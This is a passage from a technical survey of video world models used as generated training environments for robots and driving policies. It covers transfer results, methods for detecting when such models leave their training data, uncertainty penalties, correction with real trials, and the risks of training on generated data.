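The policy that practised in the video model did best on three of the four tasks, even though it had not practised these tasks there and the policy trained in SIMPLER had practised all four. Copying successful generated attempts barely helped on average, so the gain seems to come from trial and error and not just from extra generated video. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a policy that imitates generated attempts is more easily misled by the video model's errors and the judge's wrong verdicts.

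The policies trained in the video model and in SIMPLER differed in their rewards and tasks as well as their environments. The starting policy failed so often in SIMPLER that a reward for success alone gave it nothing to learn from, so Sharma and colleagues added partial rewards for steps such as grasping the object. The two policies also practised different tasks, 17 in the video model and seven in SIMPLER. Either difference could account for part of the gap in results, so the comparison doesn't prove that the video model had more realistic physics.

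The tests also resembled the video model's training data. WorldGym learned from Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of robot recordings that includes the same kind of robot and kitchen scene. The policy had not practiced the four tasks, but they were not new to the video model. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work when the starting image is very different from the video model's training data.

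The researchers also added distracting objects, new instructions and extra tasks to the training. The success rate rose from 74% to between 78% and 81%, but they measured it in WorldGym, the video model in which the policies had trained. A policy could also score higher there by learning to exploit WorldGym's errors, so these gains still need to be tested on a real robot.

In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave the video model a single image of each real test scene and let the policy practise from it. The policy's success rate at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but it generally became worse at other tasks.

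### Demonstrations recorded in a generated world

A person can also operate the robot inside the generated environment and record demonstrations for a policy to copy. Wang and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations per task this way and compared them with 100 real ones from the same starting positions. One type of policy, Diffusion Policy, averaged 87.9% with generated demonstrations and 90.3% with real ones. A second type, ACT, reached 76.2% and 73.6%, respectively.

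Wang and colleagues conclude that generated and real demonstrations are of similar quality. That fits the results for these two policies, but a third, π0.5, reached only 73.1% with generated demonstrations, compared with 88.8% with real ones. The scenes also resembled those in the video model's training data, so generating demonstrations saves robot time but doesn't widen the range of situations covered.

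### Behaviours missing from the robot recordings

The strongest evidence that a video model can teach a robot something new comes from a different method. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, used a video model to produce demonstrations of tasks that no robot had performed in its recordings:

1. They fine-tuned Wan 2.1 on nearly 2,900 recordings of a humanoid robot picking up objects and putting them down, all in one place. To preserve what the model had learned from internet video, they trained only a small set of additional weights.
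2. They gave the model a photograph and an instruction such as "water the flowers", and it generated a video of the robot doing so.
3. A second network compared frames and estimated the motor commands that would lead from one to the next.
4. A policy learned from the frames and estimated commands as if they were a real demonstration.

This directly tests whether a real robot can use knowledge from ordinary video. It isn't strictly a generated environment, because no agent acts in it while the video is being made.

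Jang and colleagues generated 50 videos for each of 14 new behaviours and trained the policy only on these. Its average success on the real robot was 43.2%, compared with 11.2% for a baseline policy of the same kind trained on the recordings of picking up and putting down. Success ranged from 10% for closing a lunchbox to 95% for watering flowers. The baseline scored above zero mainly because some tasks gave partial credit for picking up the right object. In 13 tasks set in new places, average success was 28.5%, and the baseline failed completely.

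The baseline had no demonstrations of the new tasks, so the comparison shows that generated demonstrations are much better than none, but not how they compare with real demonstrations of the same behaviours. For tasks with 10 to 13 real demonstrations each, adding generated ones raised average success from 37% to 46.4% on the humanoid robot, by 14 percentage points on one type of robot arm, and by 24.5 points on another.

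Watering flowers did not appear in the robot recordings, but it was not new to the video model, because many internet videos show people doing it. The model had to combine a familiar activity with a different body. Jang and colleagues' tests of the video models show that the robot recordings were necessary too. Before fine-tuning, AI judges found that Wan 2.1 followed the instruction in at most about 2% of videos of new behaviours. After fine-tuning, human judges put the figure at 74.5%.

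The method also avoids some errors that matter in an interactive environment, because the policy copies the movement of the arm and never learns from the result. If the generated water falls too slowly, the policy can still learn how to tilt the watering can. In a generated environment, the water would have to land in the right place, because that decides whether the policy gets a reward.

The third step is the weak point, because the network that estimates motor commands had also learned only from recordings of picking up and putting down. It had to recognise new movements as combinations of familiar ones. This may be harder for movements that differ more from reaching and gripping. Jang and colleagues note that their tasks were fairly simple and used a limited part of the robot's range of motion.

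### Driving

There is less evidence of transfer for driving, where real failures are much more dangerous. Waymo's demonstrations don't include any, but a more modest system has driven on real roads. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a policy for openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, that was trained in two simulators built from recordings of human driving. One shifts recorded images to show the road from a slightly different position, and the other is a world model.

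Policies from both simulators learned basic driving without hand-written rules, and the paper reports that they work in products that assist real drivers. Its main argument for the world model over the older simulator is that the world model should keep improving with more data and computing power, which is a prediction rather than a measured gain. The policies also control only steering, and keeping a car in its lane stays close to what human drivers do in the recordings. The paper leaves speed and braking, which matter most in an emergency, for later work. Drivers can also take over, which prevents some accidents that would otherwise reveal the policies' mistakes.

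In other research, the test often takes place in a simulator. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a policy in 100,000 imagined episodes of three seconds each, about 83 hours in total, and then trained it further in the CARLA simulator. The world model had learned from CARLA data, and the main driving test also used CARLA. Good results on that test show that practice carries over from a learned copy of CARLA to the original. The researchers also ran the policy on a small automated vehicle, which is a real-world test, but in conditions very different from motorway traffic.

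*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) uses a mixed design for the same kind of practice. The driving policy proposes a path, and a separate model of the vehicle's dynamics works out where the car would actually go. This should make the car's own movements less dependent on what the world model learned from recordings. However, the reaction of a cyclist in the next lane still has to come from the world model.

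## How can one tell that a generated environment has left its data?

A video model produces a next frame whether or not its training data covered anything similar. A generated cyclist can therefore react to a car as no real cyclist would, and the video may look just as convincing as one with a correct reaction. *MEND* (2026), which proposes a way to detect and correct such errors, gives an example in which a model predicts an agent's path through a maze. The prediction is correct at first, but by step 17 it shows the agent in a part of the maze that the agent never visits. The frames alone don't reveal the mistake, so a developer needs some other warning sign.

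### Why likelihood is a poor alarm

The obvious test, checking the probability the model itself assigns to an image, can fail badly. A generative model learns which images are common in its training data, so it should give an unfamiliar image a low likelihood, and a program could raise an alarm below some threshold. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the failure in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and believed they were the first to report it.

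"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" (Nalisnick et al., 2019) describes a test of Glow, a model that calculates exact likelihoods. Glow was trained on the small photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, then tested on photographs of house numbers. It assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photographs, at 2.39 bits per dimension against 3.46, where lower means more likely. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

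Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how much the images vary. Suppose a model describes each of an image's 3,072 colour values with a bell curve that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a typical training image, the values lie about 1 away from the mean. A plain grey image with every value at 0 has a far higher likelihood, but the model would practically never generate it, because there is only one such image and an enormous number with the typical scatter. Similarly, a street in thick fog could get a higher likelihood than a clear one, even if the training data contained no fog.

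Later work tries to correct for this. *ReAct* (2021), which proposes a different detector, cites research on two approaches. The first, the likelihood ratio, compares the scores of two models, which cancels out any advantage that plain images have under both. The second adjusts for how simple each image is.

Neither correction solves a second problem, which is that the model draws the environment's frames from its own distribution. If a car stops in 51 metres when it should need 81, every frame still shows an ordinary car on an ordinary road. Likelihood may help to check a starting image from outside the model, but it is much less useful for checking the frames the model generates next.

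### Comparing several models

Ensemble disagreement relies on the differences between models:

1. A developer trains several models, say five, on the same data but from different random starting weights.
2. At each step, all five receive the same history and action and predict what comes next.
3. A program calculates the spread of their predictions, and a large spread counts as a warning.

Models trained from different random starting weights give similar answers where data are plentiful, but the starting weights have more influence where data are scarce. Five models might predict stopping distances of 11, 11, 11, 12 and 12 metres from 45 km/h, but 51, 58, 70, 81 and 95 metres from 120 km/h. The spread at 120 km/h shows that something is wrong even if nobody knows the correct distance.

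Zidan and colleagues describe this spread as a stand-in for *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what a model has learned rather than from chance. If all five models give a pedestrian a 50% probability of stepping off the kerb, their predictions agree even though the pedestrian is unpredictable.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the method on a learned simulator for a four-legged robot, which predicts joint positions and other sensor readings, not video. Over 100 steps, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.90, so disagreement was very good at picking out the larger errors, but it was a poor guide to their size. Only 4.6% of errors fell within the spread of predictions, compared with the roughly 68% expected if that spread were a correct standard deviation.

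Singh found two reasons for the narrow spread. The five models had 89% of their parameters in common, so they could easily make the same mistake. The program also fed the average of their predictions back to all of them after every step, which stopped them from drifting apart as errors built up. When each model continued from its own predictions instead, the share rose to 33%.

### When the models agree and are all wrong

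In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem in the type of world model used by Dreamer, a reinforcement learning system. This model compresses camera images into a short description and predicts how that description changes. They trained it on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, and measured disagreement among five extra predictors.

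Rollouts that started in unfamiliar states tended to drift towards states that were common in training. There the five predictors agreed again, even though the rollout had moved further from what the real simulator would have shown. If those states also had high rewards, the model overestimated how well the policy would do. The evidence for the drift comes largely from plots of individual rollouts, and Berger and colleagues present it as an observation rather than a definitive finding.

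A detector that measures disagreement between models can miss an error once the video looks familiar again, because each later prediction can be reasonable by itself. Suppose a generated car enters a kind of skid that the data do not cover, and half a second later the model shows it driving straight. Five models will agree on how the car continues from there, but the real car would still be skidding. The balls that returned to familiar speeds in Kang and colleagues' experiments would cause the same problem. A developer should therefore record the highest disagreement in a rollout, since it may last only briefly.

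Sometimes there may be no useful warning. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) studied five models that predict image features for a simulated running robot. The models' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with error when the actions came from a policy for the task, but only 0.03 when they were random. This is a problem for reinforcement learning because a policy often acts almost at random at the start of training.

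Another type of model didn't show this failure, with a correlation of 0.78 across a range of familiar and unfamiliar situations. Adding a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking of errors in the models on which Vakalis developed it, but slightly worsened the ranking in two other types. A detector that works for one video model therefore needs to be tested again before a developer relies on it for another.

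### Cheaper warning signs

Training five copies of a video model with billions of parameters is usually too expensive. A cheaper substitute is to generate the same step several times from one model, with different starting noise, and compare the results. However, the results may differ because the model lacks data or because the outcome is uncertain, as when a pedestrian could go either way. The comparison also misses consistent mistakes. A model that makes a box fall wherever it sits on the desk, a tendency seen in *The Flip Test*, would show it falling every time.

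*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) combines this variation between draws with two other signals. One is how much the model's compressed prediction changes when it is turned into an image and compressed again. The other is how much the predicted frame still shifts during the later denoising steps. The paper divides all three signals by the amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise them even when the prediction is right.

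The three signals were tested on a world model with 350 million parameters, trained on video from 200 simulated tasks. In 9,000 clips kept out of training, all three rose with the actual error. But the clips came from the same 200 tasks, so this is weaker evidence of how the signals behave in entirely new situations.

A signal could fail in one of their own examples, where a model given an unfamiliar maze may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. Those familiar walls could then survive the round trip almost unchanged. A developer can compare the model's reconstruction of the starting frame with the real image, but the frames that follow have no real image to compare against.

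### A confidence for every part of the frame

Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, train a network to predict which parts of a generated video are accurate. Their method, C³, attaches it to a video model and gives it access to the model's internal activity. Training works like this:

1. The video model predicts the continuation of a recorded robot movement.
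2. A program compares each small piece of the compressed prediction with the recording. It assigns the label y = 1 if the error is within a chosen tolerance and y = 0 if not.
3. The added network outputs a confidence q for each piece, and training reduces (q − y)².

This penalty is lowest on average when the confidence matches the actual rate of accuracy. If pieces of a certain kind are accurate 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 for a confidence of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.30 for 1.

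Mei and colleagues used two collections of robot recordings, Bridge and DROID. Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches accuracy, so that pieces with a confidence of 80% are accurate 80% of the time. On DROID recordings kept out of training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.07.

The out-of-distribution test used 50 recorded movements of a real robot arm in a toy kitchen like those in Bridge. Ten each had unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects and gripper attachments, such as a towel. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.10, and the largest in any confidence group was 0.17. Under extreme lighting, the video model recoloured the scene to look more like its training data, but C³ marked the recoloured areas as uncertain, so an error can sometimes be detected even when it makes the scene look more familiar.

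For detecting errors, it matters more that confidence falls where errors are large than that the calibration gap is small. If 90% of all pieces were accurate, a network that always output 90% would be perfectly calibrated but detect nothing. In one comparison, C³'s confidence had a modest correlation with error, at −0.36. The variation between several generated videos did about as well, at 0.42, but required more computing. The raw noise in the diffusion process had no significant relationship with error.

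Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical guarantee of calibration applies only within the training distribution. The 50 movements show that C³ can work beyond it, but they mostly tested changes to the scene, not reckless actions. C³ also estimates uncertainty for small pieces of a frame, and a robot's success may depend on only a few of them, such as those that show whether the cup is still in the gripper. When the video model receives only a short history, C³ may also fail to track uncertain areas over time.

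### Making the agent cautious

Pessimistic training uses such a signal to reduce the agent's reward wherever the model is unsure:

penalised reward = r − λu

Here r is the reward in the model, u is the uncertainty (for example, the spread of an ensemble's predictions), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a robot can pick up a cup by the handle or the rim, and the recordings contain many handle grasps but few rim grasps.

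| Grasp | Reward r | Uncertainty u | Result with λ = 0 | Result with λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handle | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Rim | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Without the penalty, training favours the rim. With λ = 1, it favours the handle, and the switch happens at about λ = 0.57. The penalty makes model exploitation harder if u is high where the model overestimates the reward.

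A large enough penalty guarantees that a policy's penalised value in the model is no higher than its true value. By the earlier bound, an error of ε in the probabilities for one step can change the policy's value by at most γεR / (1 − γ), so the guarantee holds if λu is at least that large at every step.

The guarantee holds only if u is the right size, and the spread in Singh's test was about eight times smaller than the error even after a single step. If both uncertainties in the table were eight times smaller, the rim would again have the higher value, 0.85 to 0.69. Setting λ to 8 would correct this, but only if the spread were too small by the same factor everywhere. In Singh's test, the necessary correction grew from 6.6 at one step to 42 over 368 steps. Singh did not train a policy, so the practical harm is unclear. If all the models agree on a wrong prediction, u is close to zero and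 no realistic value of λ helps.

Researchers have tried variations on the penalty. In *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), u includes disagreement about the reward as well as the next state. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) ends a rollout when the spread passes a threshold. This keeps the agent from practising in the unreliable part, but also from learning what to do there.

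Pessimism works best when the agent can avoid the unfamiliar situation. Unlike a robot that can choose the handle, a driver can't control whether a child runs into the road. If the model's predictions for braking and swerving are equally uncertain, the penalty lowers both rewards by the same amount, so the choice still depends on those unreliable predictions.

### Correcting simulated results with real trials

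All these signals come from models, so a developer also needs some real results. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, show how a small number of real trials can correct a large number of simulated ones. In its simplest form, their method, SureSim, estimates a policy's real average score as

estimate = average of (Yᵢ − fᵢ) over the paired trials + average of f over the extra simulations

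where Yᵢ is the real score in situation i and fᵢ is the simulated score in a copy of that situation. Suppose a robot succeeds in 42 of 60 real trials (70%), but in only 30 of the 60 matching simulations (50%). The simulator is therefore 20 points too low. If the policy succeeds in 55% of 700 further simulations, the estimate is 75%.

SureSim also gives a confidence interval, which at the setting used in the experiments contains the true average at least 90% of the time. This holds even with few real trials and no matter how inaccurate the simulator is, because a bad simulator only makes the interval wider. But the developer must draw the situations at random from the range that the result is supposed to cover.

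How much the simulations help depends on how well they predict individual trials. Badithela and colleagues tested two robot policies on picking up objects, using a hand-built simulator. For the first policy, simulated and real scores from paired trials had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulations to 60 paired trials narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. They estimated that reaching the same precision without simulation would have taken over 25% more trials on the real robot. For the second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the estimated saving was over 20%. In an easier version of that test, the correlation was about zero and the simulations didn't help.

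More simulations can't narrow the interval indefinitely, because the size of the correction still depends on 60 real trials. The guarantee is only approximate in these experiments, since the extra simulated objects came from a separate library filtered to resemble the real ones.

Badithela and colleagues leave video models to future work. The high correlations in the Veo robotics study don't show how much SureSim would gain from a video model, because they are based on average scores across policies or conditions. A simulator could rank eight policies correctly and still be poor at predicting whether a particular attempt will succeed.

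A developer can deliberately vary the real trials, for example by deciding in advance to run 20 in daylight, 20 at night and 20 in rain. The developer would choose situations at random within each group and weight the groups by how common they are. An interval for each group would show whether the simulator is much worse in rain, but with 20 trials it would be wide.

### Events that nobody can stage

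SureSim needs a real result for every pair, which a developer can't collect for a child running in front of a car. Its interval also covers an average, and an event that happens once in 10,000 trips hardly changes that average. Other checks can still expose errors in the environment, but they can't establish how often a policy would fail.

A developer can test a video model against recordings of real dangerous events, provided the model did not train on them. Researchers did this with dashcam footage, giving the model the seconds before a crash and comparing its continuation with the real one. If there are enough recordings of a type of event, a developer can also withhold them all from training and then test the model on them, as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones. The result shows how the model handles that type of event when it is missing from the training data, but the model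 may handle other missing types differently.

A developer can check a generated event against known physical laws without a recording of the real event. On the same road, doubling a car's speed should quadruple its braking distance, so if the generated distance grows only two and a half times, the environment is wrong. Few of the world models that Wang and colleagues surveyed output positions, so the developer usually has to measure these distances from the frames.

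A developer can also change only the action and compare the rollouts. If the car brakes in one and accelerates in the other, the outcomes should differ in the right direction. Vakalis made a stricter version of this comparison in a simulator where she could carry out both actions. In three models, a simple readout could recover the robot's current speed from the model's internal state, but the models' predictions of how changing the action would affect that speed were less accurate than assuming no effect.

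Milder versions of an event are often safe to stage. A test driver can brake hard from 50, 70 and 90 km/h on a closed track, with a foam figure in place of a child. If the error in the generated stopping distance grows steadily with speed, there is little reason to trust the model at 120 km/h. Good results up to 90 km/h are encouraging, but 120 km/h would still be extrapolation.

To check the full event, the developer can compare the video model with a hand-built simulator. If the two disagree widely, at least one is wrong. Agreement is better evidence if they were developed independently, so CARLA is not a suitable check for a driving model that learned about crashes from CARLA clips.

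## What extends a generated environment beyond its original data?

A warning signal can show a developer where a video model lacks data, but the missing information has to come from another source, such as further recordings or a programmer's equations. Each of these sources fills a different kind of gap.

### More varied recordings

The most direct way to extend a generated environment is to train the model on recordings of more kinds of situations. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) identify dependence on the training distribution as a key limitation of earlier driving generators. Those generators struggle with accidents and extreme weather because real recordings contain so few examples. The team further trained a general NVIDIA video model on about 20,000 hours of driving, which NVIDIA had selected from a larger collection to match a target mix of weather, light,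 traffic density, speed and driving behaviour.

Ren and colleagues didn't train a second model on an unbalanced selection of the same size, so it's unclear how much the balance contributed. In Kang and colleagues' experiments with falling objects, models trained on more combinations produced far more plausible videos of unseen combinations, which gives some reason to think balance helps.

What Ren and colleagues did measure is how useful the model's generated clips are for training other networks. They made the clips in four steps:

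1. A program draws the lanes, signs and road users of a recorded drive as simple lines and boxes, as the car's camera would see them.
2. A language model rewrites the description of the drive with different weather or a different time of day, and leaves everything else alone.
3. The video model generates a clip that matches both the drawing and the new description.
4. Another AI model discards clips with visible faults, such as vanishing objects. It rejected 3%.

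One of the rewritten descriptions in the paper includes palm trees dusted with snow. The lanes stay in the same place in the new clip, so the labels from the original recording still fit.

The researchers used these clips to train a network that finds lane markings, starting from 2,000 real clips. For comparison, they tried ordinary image filters, which add rain, fog or darkness to the pixels. The table shows the network's F1 score, which is high only if it finds most of the markings and reports few false ones. For the last two rows, they trained the network on equal numbers of real and altered clips.

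| Added training data | All test clips | Rain | Fog | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Filtered clips | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| Generated clips | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

The generated clips helped most in rain and fog, but simple filters achieved about half of that gain. Generated clips also help less as the amount of real data grows. They improved the score in fog by about 9% with 2,000 real clips, but by only 2.4% with 20,000.

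These clips recombine appearances but keep the physics of the recorded drive. The new description changes the weather, but the camera still follows the recorded path, so a dry-road drive keeps its speeds and braking distances when the clip shows snow. That does no harm to a lane detector, but a driving policy that learns from such clips is trained on snow paired with dry-road driving. Ren and colleagues trained policies this way, and the policies' average error in predicting a driver's path fell from 1.026 to 0.976 with 135,000 real clips. This average doesn't show whether a policy brakes early enough on snow.

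A company can also use ordinary dashcam videos, not just recordings from its own sensor-equipped cars. A companion model estimates the lanes, bounding boxes and distances in a dashcam video, so a collision that somebody else filmed can become the layout for new clips. Ren and colleagues used this model on real clips of sharp left turns and of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, which were scarce in their training set. From about 600 of these clips, they generated 3,000 with different weather. Adding the generated clips lowered the policy's error in scenes with vulnerable road users from 0.774 to 0.692 but hardly changed its overall error. The video model changed only the weather, so the pedestrians' movements still came from the original recordings.

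### A few real examples

Some objects are so rare that balancing the data can't help much. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) give the example of a truck hauling large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind. They found fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

The video model accepts a 3D box, a category, a reference picture and a written description for each object in the scene. To train it to generate the truck, the researchers froze the model's existing weights and trained a small set of additional weights for a few hundred steps. Half of the training samples came from the few truck clips, and the other half came from ordinary driving so that positions, weather and light would remain controllable.

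The researchers then generated 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks and added them to 50,000 real clips for training an object detector. The detector's recall for these trucks (the share it found) rose from 1.0% to 69.7%. Its score on ordinary objects stayed about the same, at 66.8% compared with 66.7%.

The improvement is very large, but the test included only 99 labelled boxes, of which the detector found one before and 69 after. At ten frames per second, one truck in one ten-second clip could supply that many boxes. Cheng and colleagues don't state where the boxes came from. If they show the same trucks as the fine-tuning clips, the result is weak evidence that the detector would find other trucks. The study also lacks a comparison with a detector trained on many copies of the few real clips, so it's unclear how much of the gain required a video model.

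The method has a good chance of working in this case because the truck is unusual only in its appearance. A few clips show what it looks like, and the rest of the data shows how large vehicles move and how rain changes a scene. The model can even generate the truck without any truck clips if a developer edits a truck into the first frame, though the only evidence for this is examples. The model doesn't learn what happens when a tree slides off the load in either case. A policy driving behind the truck would need training on such events, although a detector would not. Cheng and colleagues leave tests with a driving policy to future work.

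### Deliberate failures

Most recordings contain few mistakes, so ReSim added reckless driving clips from CARLA. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for robots. It first trains an expert policy in a hand-built simulator, then alternates it with earlier, less skilled versions of itself and periodically adds brief random disturbances to the actions. The resulting data include failed attempts and recoveries as well as successes.

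They train a world model on these data to predict the reward and a compressed description of the next moments, but no video. To choose an action, the robot's planning program samples many sequences of movements, uses the model to predict the outcome of each, and favours those with the best predicted outcomes. The model therefore has to predict the outcomes of bad movements accurately too, or the program may select one.

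Training on more varied actions greatly increased success rates. In simulation, a robot arm inserted a peg into a hole in 90% of attempts when the model had learned from the mixed data, compared with 10% when the model had learned from the same amount of data from the expert alone. For attaching a table leg, the figures were 85% and 5%. The amount of data also mattered, since a tenth of the mixed data gave only 6% on the peg task.

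Mistakes made in a simulator follow the simulator's physics, which may be wrong. Levy and colleagues corrected for this by using 15 to 30 minutes of data from the real robot to update only the part of the model that predicts how the situation changes. In one test, a four-legged robot walked over a slope covered in Teflon. The model predicted that the robot's foot would hold before the update, and that it would slip afterwards. The real trials added information about friction to the wide range of movements and consequences that the simulator had supplied.

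A video model might not benefit as much. When Levy and colleagues also trained their model to reconstruct its raw observations, success on the peg task dropped from 90% to 32%, though the four-legged robot did slightly better. They attribute the drop to the model encoding irrelevant details, such as the textures and lighting they had randomised. A video model can't leave out such details, because it outputs images. The method also depends on a simulator that covers the task broadly, so it can't supply a kind of accident that the simulator doesn't represent.

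### Written laws

A developer can also leave the physics to the hand-built simulator permanently and use the video model only to make the result look real:

1. The simulator calculates the position of every object at every moment.
2. It outputs each moment as simple images, such as a depth map, which gives the distance to the surface at each pixel, and a segmentation map, which marks the object each pixel belongs to.
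3. The video model generates realistic frames that match these maps.

NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer models carry out the third step. *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025) shows simulated robot videos with new lighting, colours, textures and background objects. The robot's movements remain plausible, and combining several maps preserved its shape better than using one. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) presents a successor that accumulates fewer errors over long videos. The paper also tests whether changing the look of real demonstrations can prepare a robot policy for unfamiliar scenes.

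NVIDIA now offers this design alongside the fully learned one. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes three models built on the same base. One model, by itself, predicts the results of a robot's actions. The other two turn control maps into video, and one of these produces several synchronised camera views and lidar for driving.

When a simulator computes the motion, it can calculate a car's stopping distance even at speeds missing from the training video. The video model only has to draw the car in the right place in each frame, and its training data include plenty of cars. The training data then limit the environment's appearance but not its dynamics. If the training video contained no overturned beet harvester, the model may draw one badly or make it look like a more common machine, but the harvester still blocks the road where the simulator put it.

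The simulator and the video model can contradict each other. If the prompt specifies ice but nobody lowers the friction in the simulator, the road looks icy and the car stops as if the road were dry. The snowy clips in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* have the same weakness, although their motion comes from a recording. The video model also has to generate details that the maps leave out. If the simulator doesn't include the spray behind a lorry, for example, the video model adds it, and the spray may hide a cyclist whom the policy should detect.

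This design also brings back work that generated environments were supposed to avoid. Before the video model can render an elephant, somebody has to build its body, program its walk and specify what happens when a car hits it. Ren and colleagues describe physics-based simulators as labour-intensive for the rare conditions that matter, such as snowy nights and collisions between several vehicles. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *PhysRAG* that video generators guided by simulators follow the laws somebody wrote down but struggle with anything outside them, such as heat, which is hard to simulate. Written laws therefore make it easy to simulate unfamiliar speeds, masses and friction values, but each unfamiliar kind of object or process requires more engineering.

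Of the results here, those on lane detection come closest to measuring this design, because Ren and colleagues' generator is a driving version of Cosmos-Transfer1. But the generator's layouts came from recorded drives, so the results don't show how well it renders events that only a simulator could supply.

Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, use a pretrained video model as the robot's policy and train it on about 800 demonstrations per task from a hand-built simulator, with randomised textures, lighting, camera positions and object placements. Without any real demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts on a real robot arm. A different type of policy, trained on 50 real demonstrations per task, succeeded in 10 of 40. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance, but the result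 shows that a video model trained on simulated demonstrations can control a real robot well enough to complete some tasks. Wang and colleagues did not test how much of the success came from the video pretraining and how much from the randomisation.

### Learning from people's preferences

Physics-directed training tries to correct the video model itself, without writing any laws into it. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PhyWorld*, use people's judgements of which videos look more plausible. About 350 people rated 2,000 videos, which eight models had generated from 250 prompts. From these the researchers took 1,000 pairs, each with two videos of the same prompt, one of which had a clearly higher rating. Training then reduces

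loss = −log s(βΔ), with Δ = (e_worse − e_better) − (e⁰_worse − e⁰_better)

Here e is the model's error when it removes noise from a video, and e⁰ is the same error before this stage of training. The function s turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which the researchers set to 100, controls how strongly each preference counts. Suppose both errors start at 0.050, so that Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the error then falls to 0.048 for the better video and rises to 0.052 for the worse one, Δ is 0.004 and the loss drops to 0.51. The model has shifted towards the kind of video people preferred. The formula has no term for gravity or momentum, so whatever the model learns about them comes from the rated videos.

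On a scale from 1 to 5, an automated judge gave PhyWorld an average of 3.09, only slightly above the 2.99 it gave the model PhyWorld was based on. Scores for shadows and reflections rose by 0.21, but scores for solid bodies rose by only 0.05 and for fluids by 0.01. The small gain for solid bodies can hardly be due to a shortage of examples, because more than half of the training pairs showed collisions or rebounds.

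PhyWorld was trained and tested on the same seven classes of event, including collisions, breakage and fluids. Zhao and colleagues set aside 42 prompts for evaluation, but their main results cover all 250, including those that supplied the training pairs. The judge was also trained on ratings from the same pool. The results therefore don't establish an improvement on new prompts, let alone on new kinds of event. A suitable test would be to train the model without any pairs that show fluids, then score it on fluids.

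An earlier stage of PhyWorld's training may even have narrowed the range of motion the model learned from. To get smooth, stable video, Zhao and colleagues filtered that stage's data to remove clips with rapid or erratic motion, the kind that occurs in crashes and falls.

Preference training also depends on the videos available for comparison. Both videos in a pair may get an event wrong, as would be likely with the stone in melting ice from Gao and colleagues' tests. The preferred video is then only less wrong, or perhaps just more visually appealing.

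*PhysRAG* instead gives the model an example during generation. A program searches a library of 170 real videos, ten for each of 17 phenomena such as collision and combustion, and passes features of the most relevant one to the video model. The researchers report better scores for physics and visual quality. But if a prompt involves a phenomenon outside the 17, the closest video in the library may mislead the model.

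### Training on the model's own output

A developer who is short of rare clips may generate more, train the next version of the video model on them, and repeat. Without outside input, the model gains no information about the world and gradually loses some. Shumailov and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2024 with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained successive generations of models, including language models, on the output of the previous one. The rare cases disappeared first, and the output of later generations resembled the original data less and less.

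This happens even if each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. Suppose five of 10,000 real clips show a particular kind of accident. If the first model generates 10,000 new clips, an average of five will show the accident, but there could be three or eight by chance. The next model trains on those clips, and the number shifts by chance again. If it ever reaches zero, no later model can learn the accident, because no clip shows it. The probability that the accident disappears within ten generations is about 42%. If 500 of the original clips show it, the probability is practically zero.

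Real video models would probably lose rare cases faster, because they also tend to replace a rare scene with its common version, as Kang and Zwicker found with snowy beaches. If a model does this half the time, five clips of a rare scene become 2.5 on average after one generation.

Keeping the real data largely prevents the collapse. In one of Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, a language model degraded much less when a tenth of the original data stayed in the mix. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that errors kept growing when new data replaced the old in each generation, but stayed within a limit when new data was added to the old. The paper proves this limit for a simple statistical model and reports the same result in larger networks that generate text, images and molecular structures. In the example above, the five real clips would be in every training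 set, so the accident could not vanish, but the model would still have only those five recordings to learn from.

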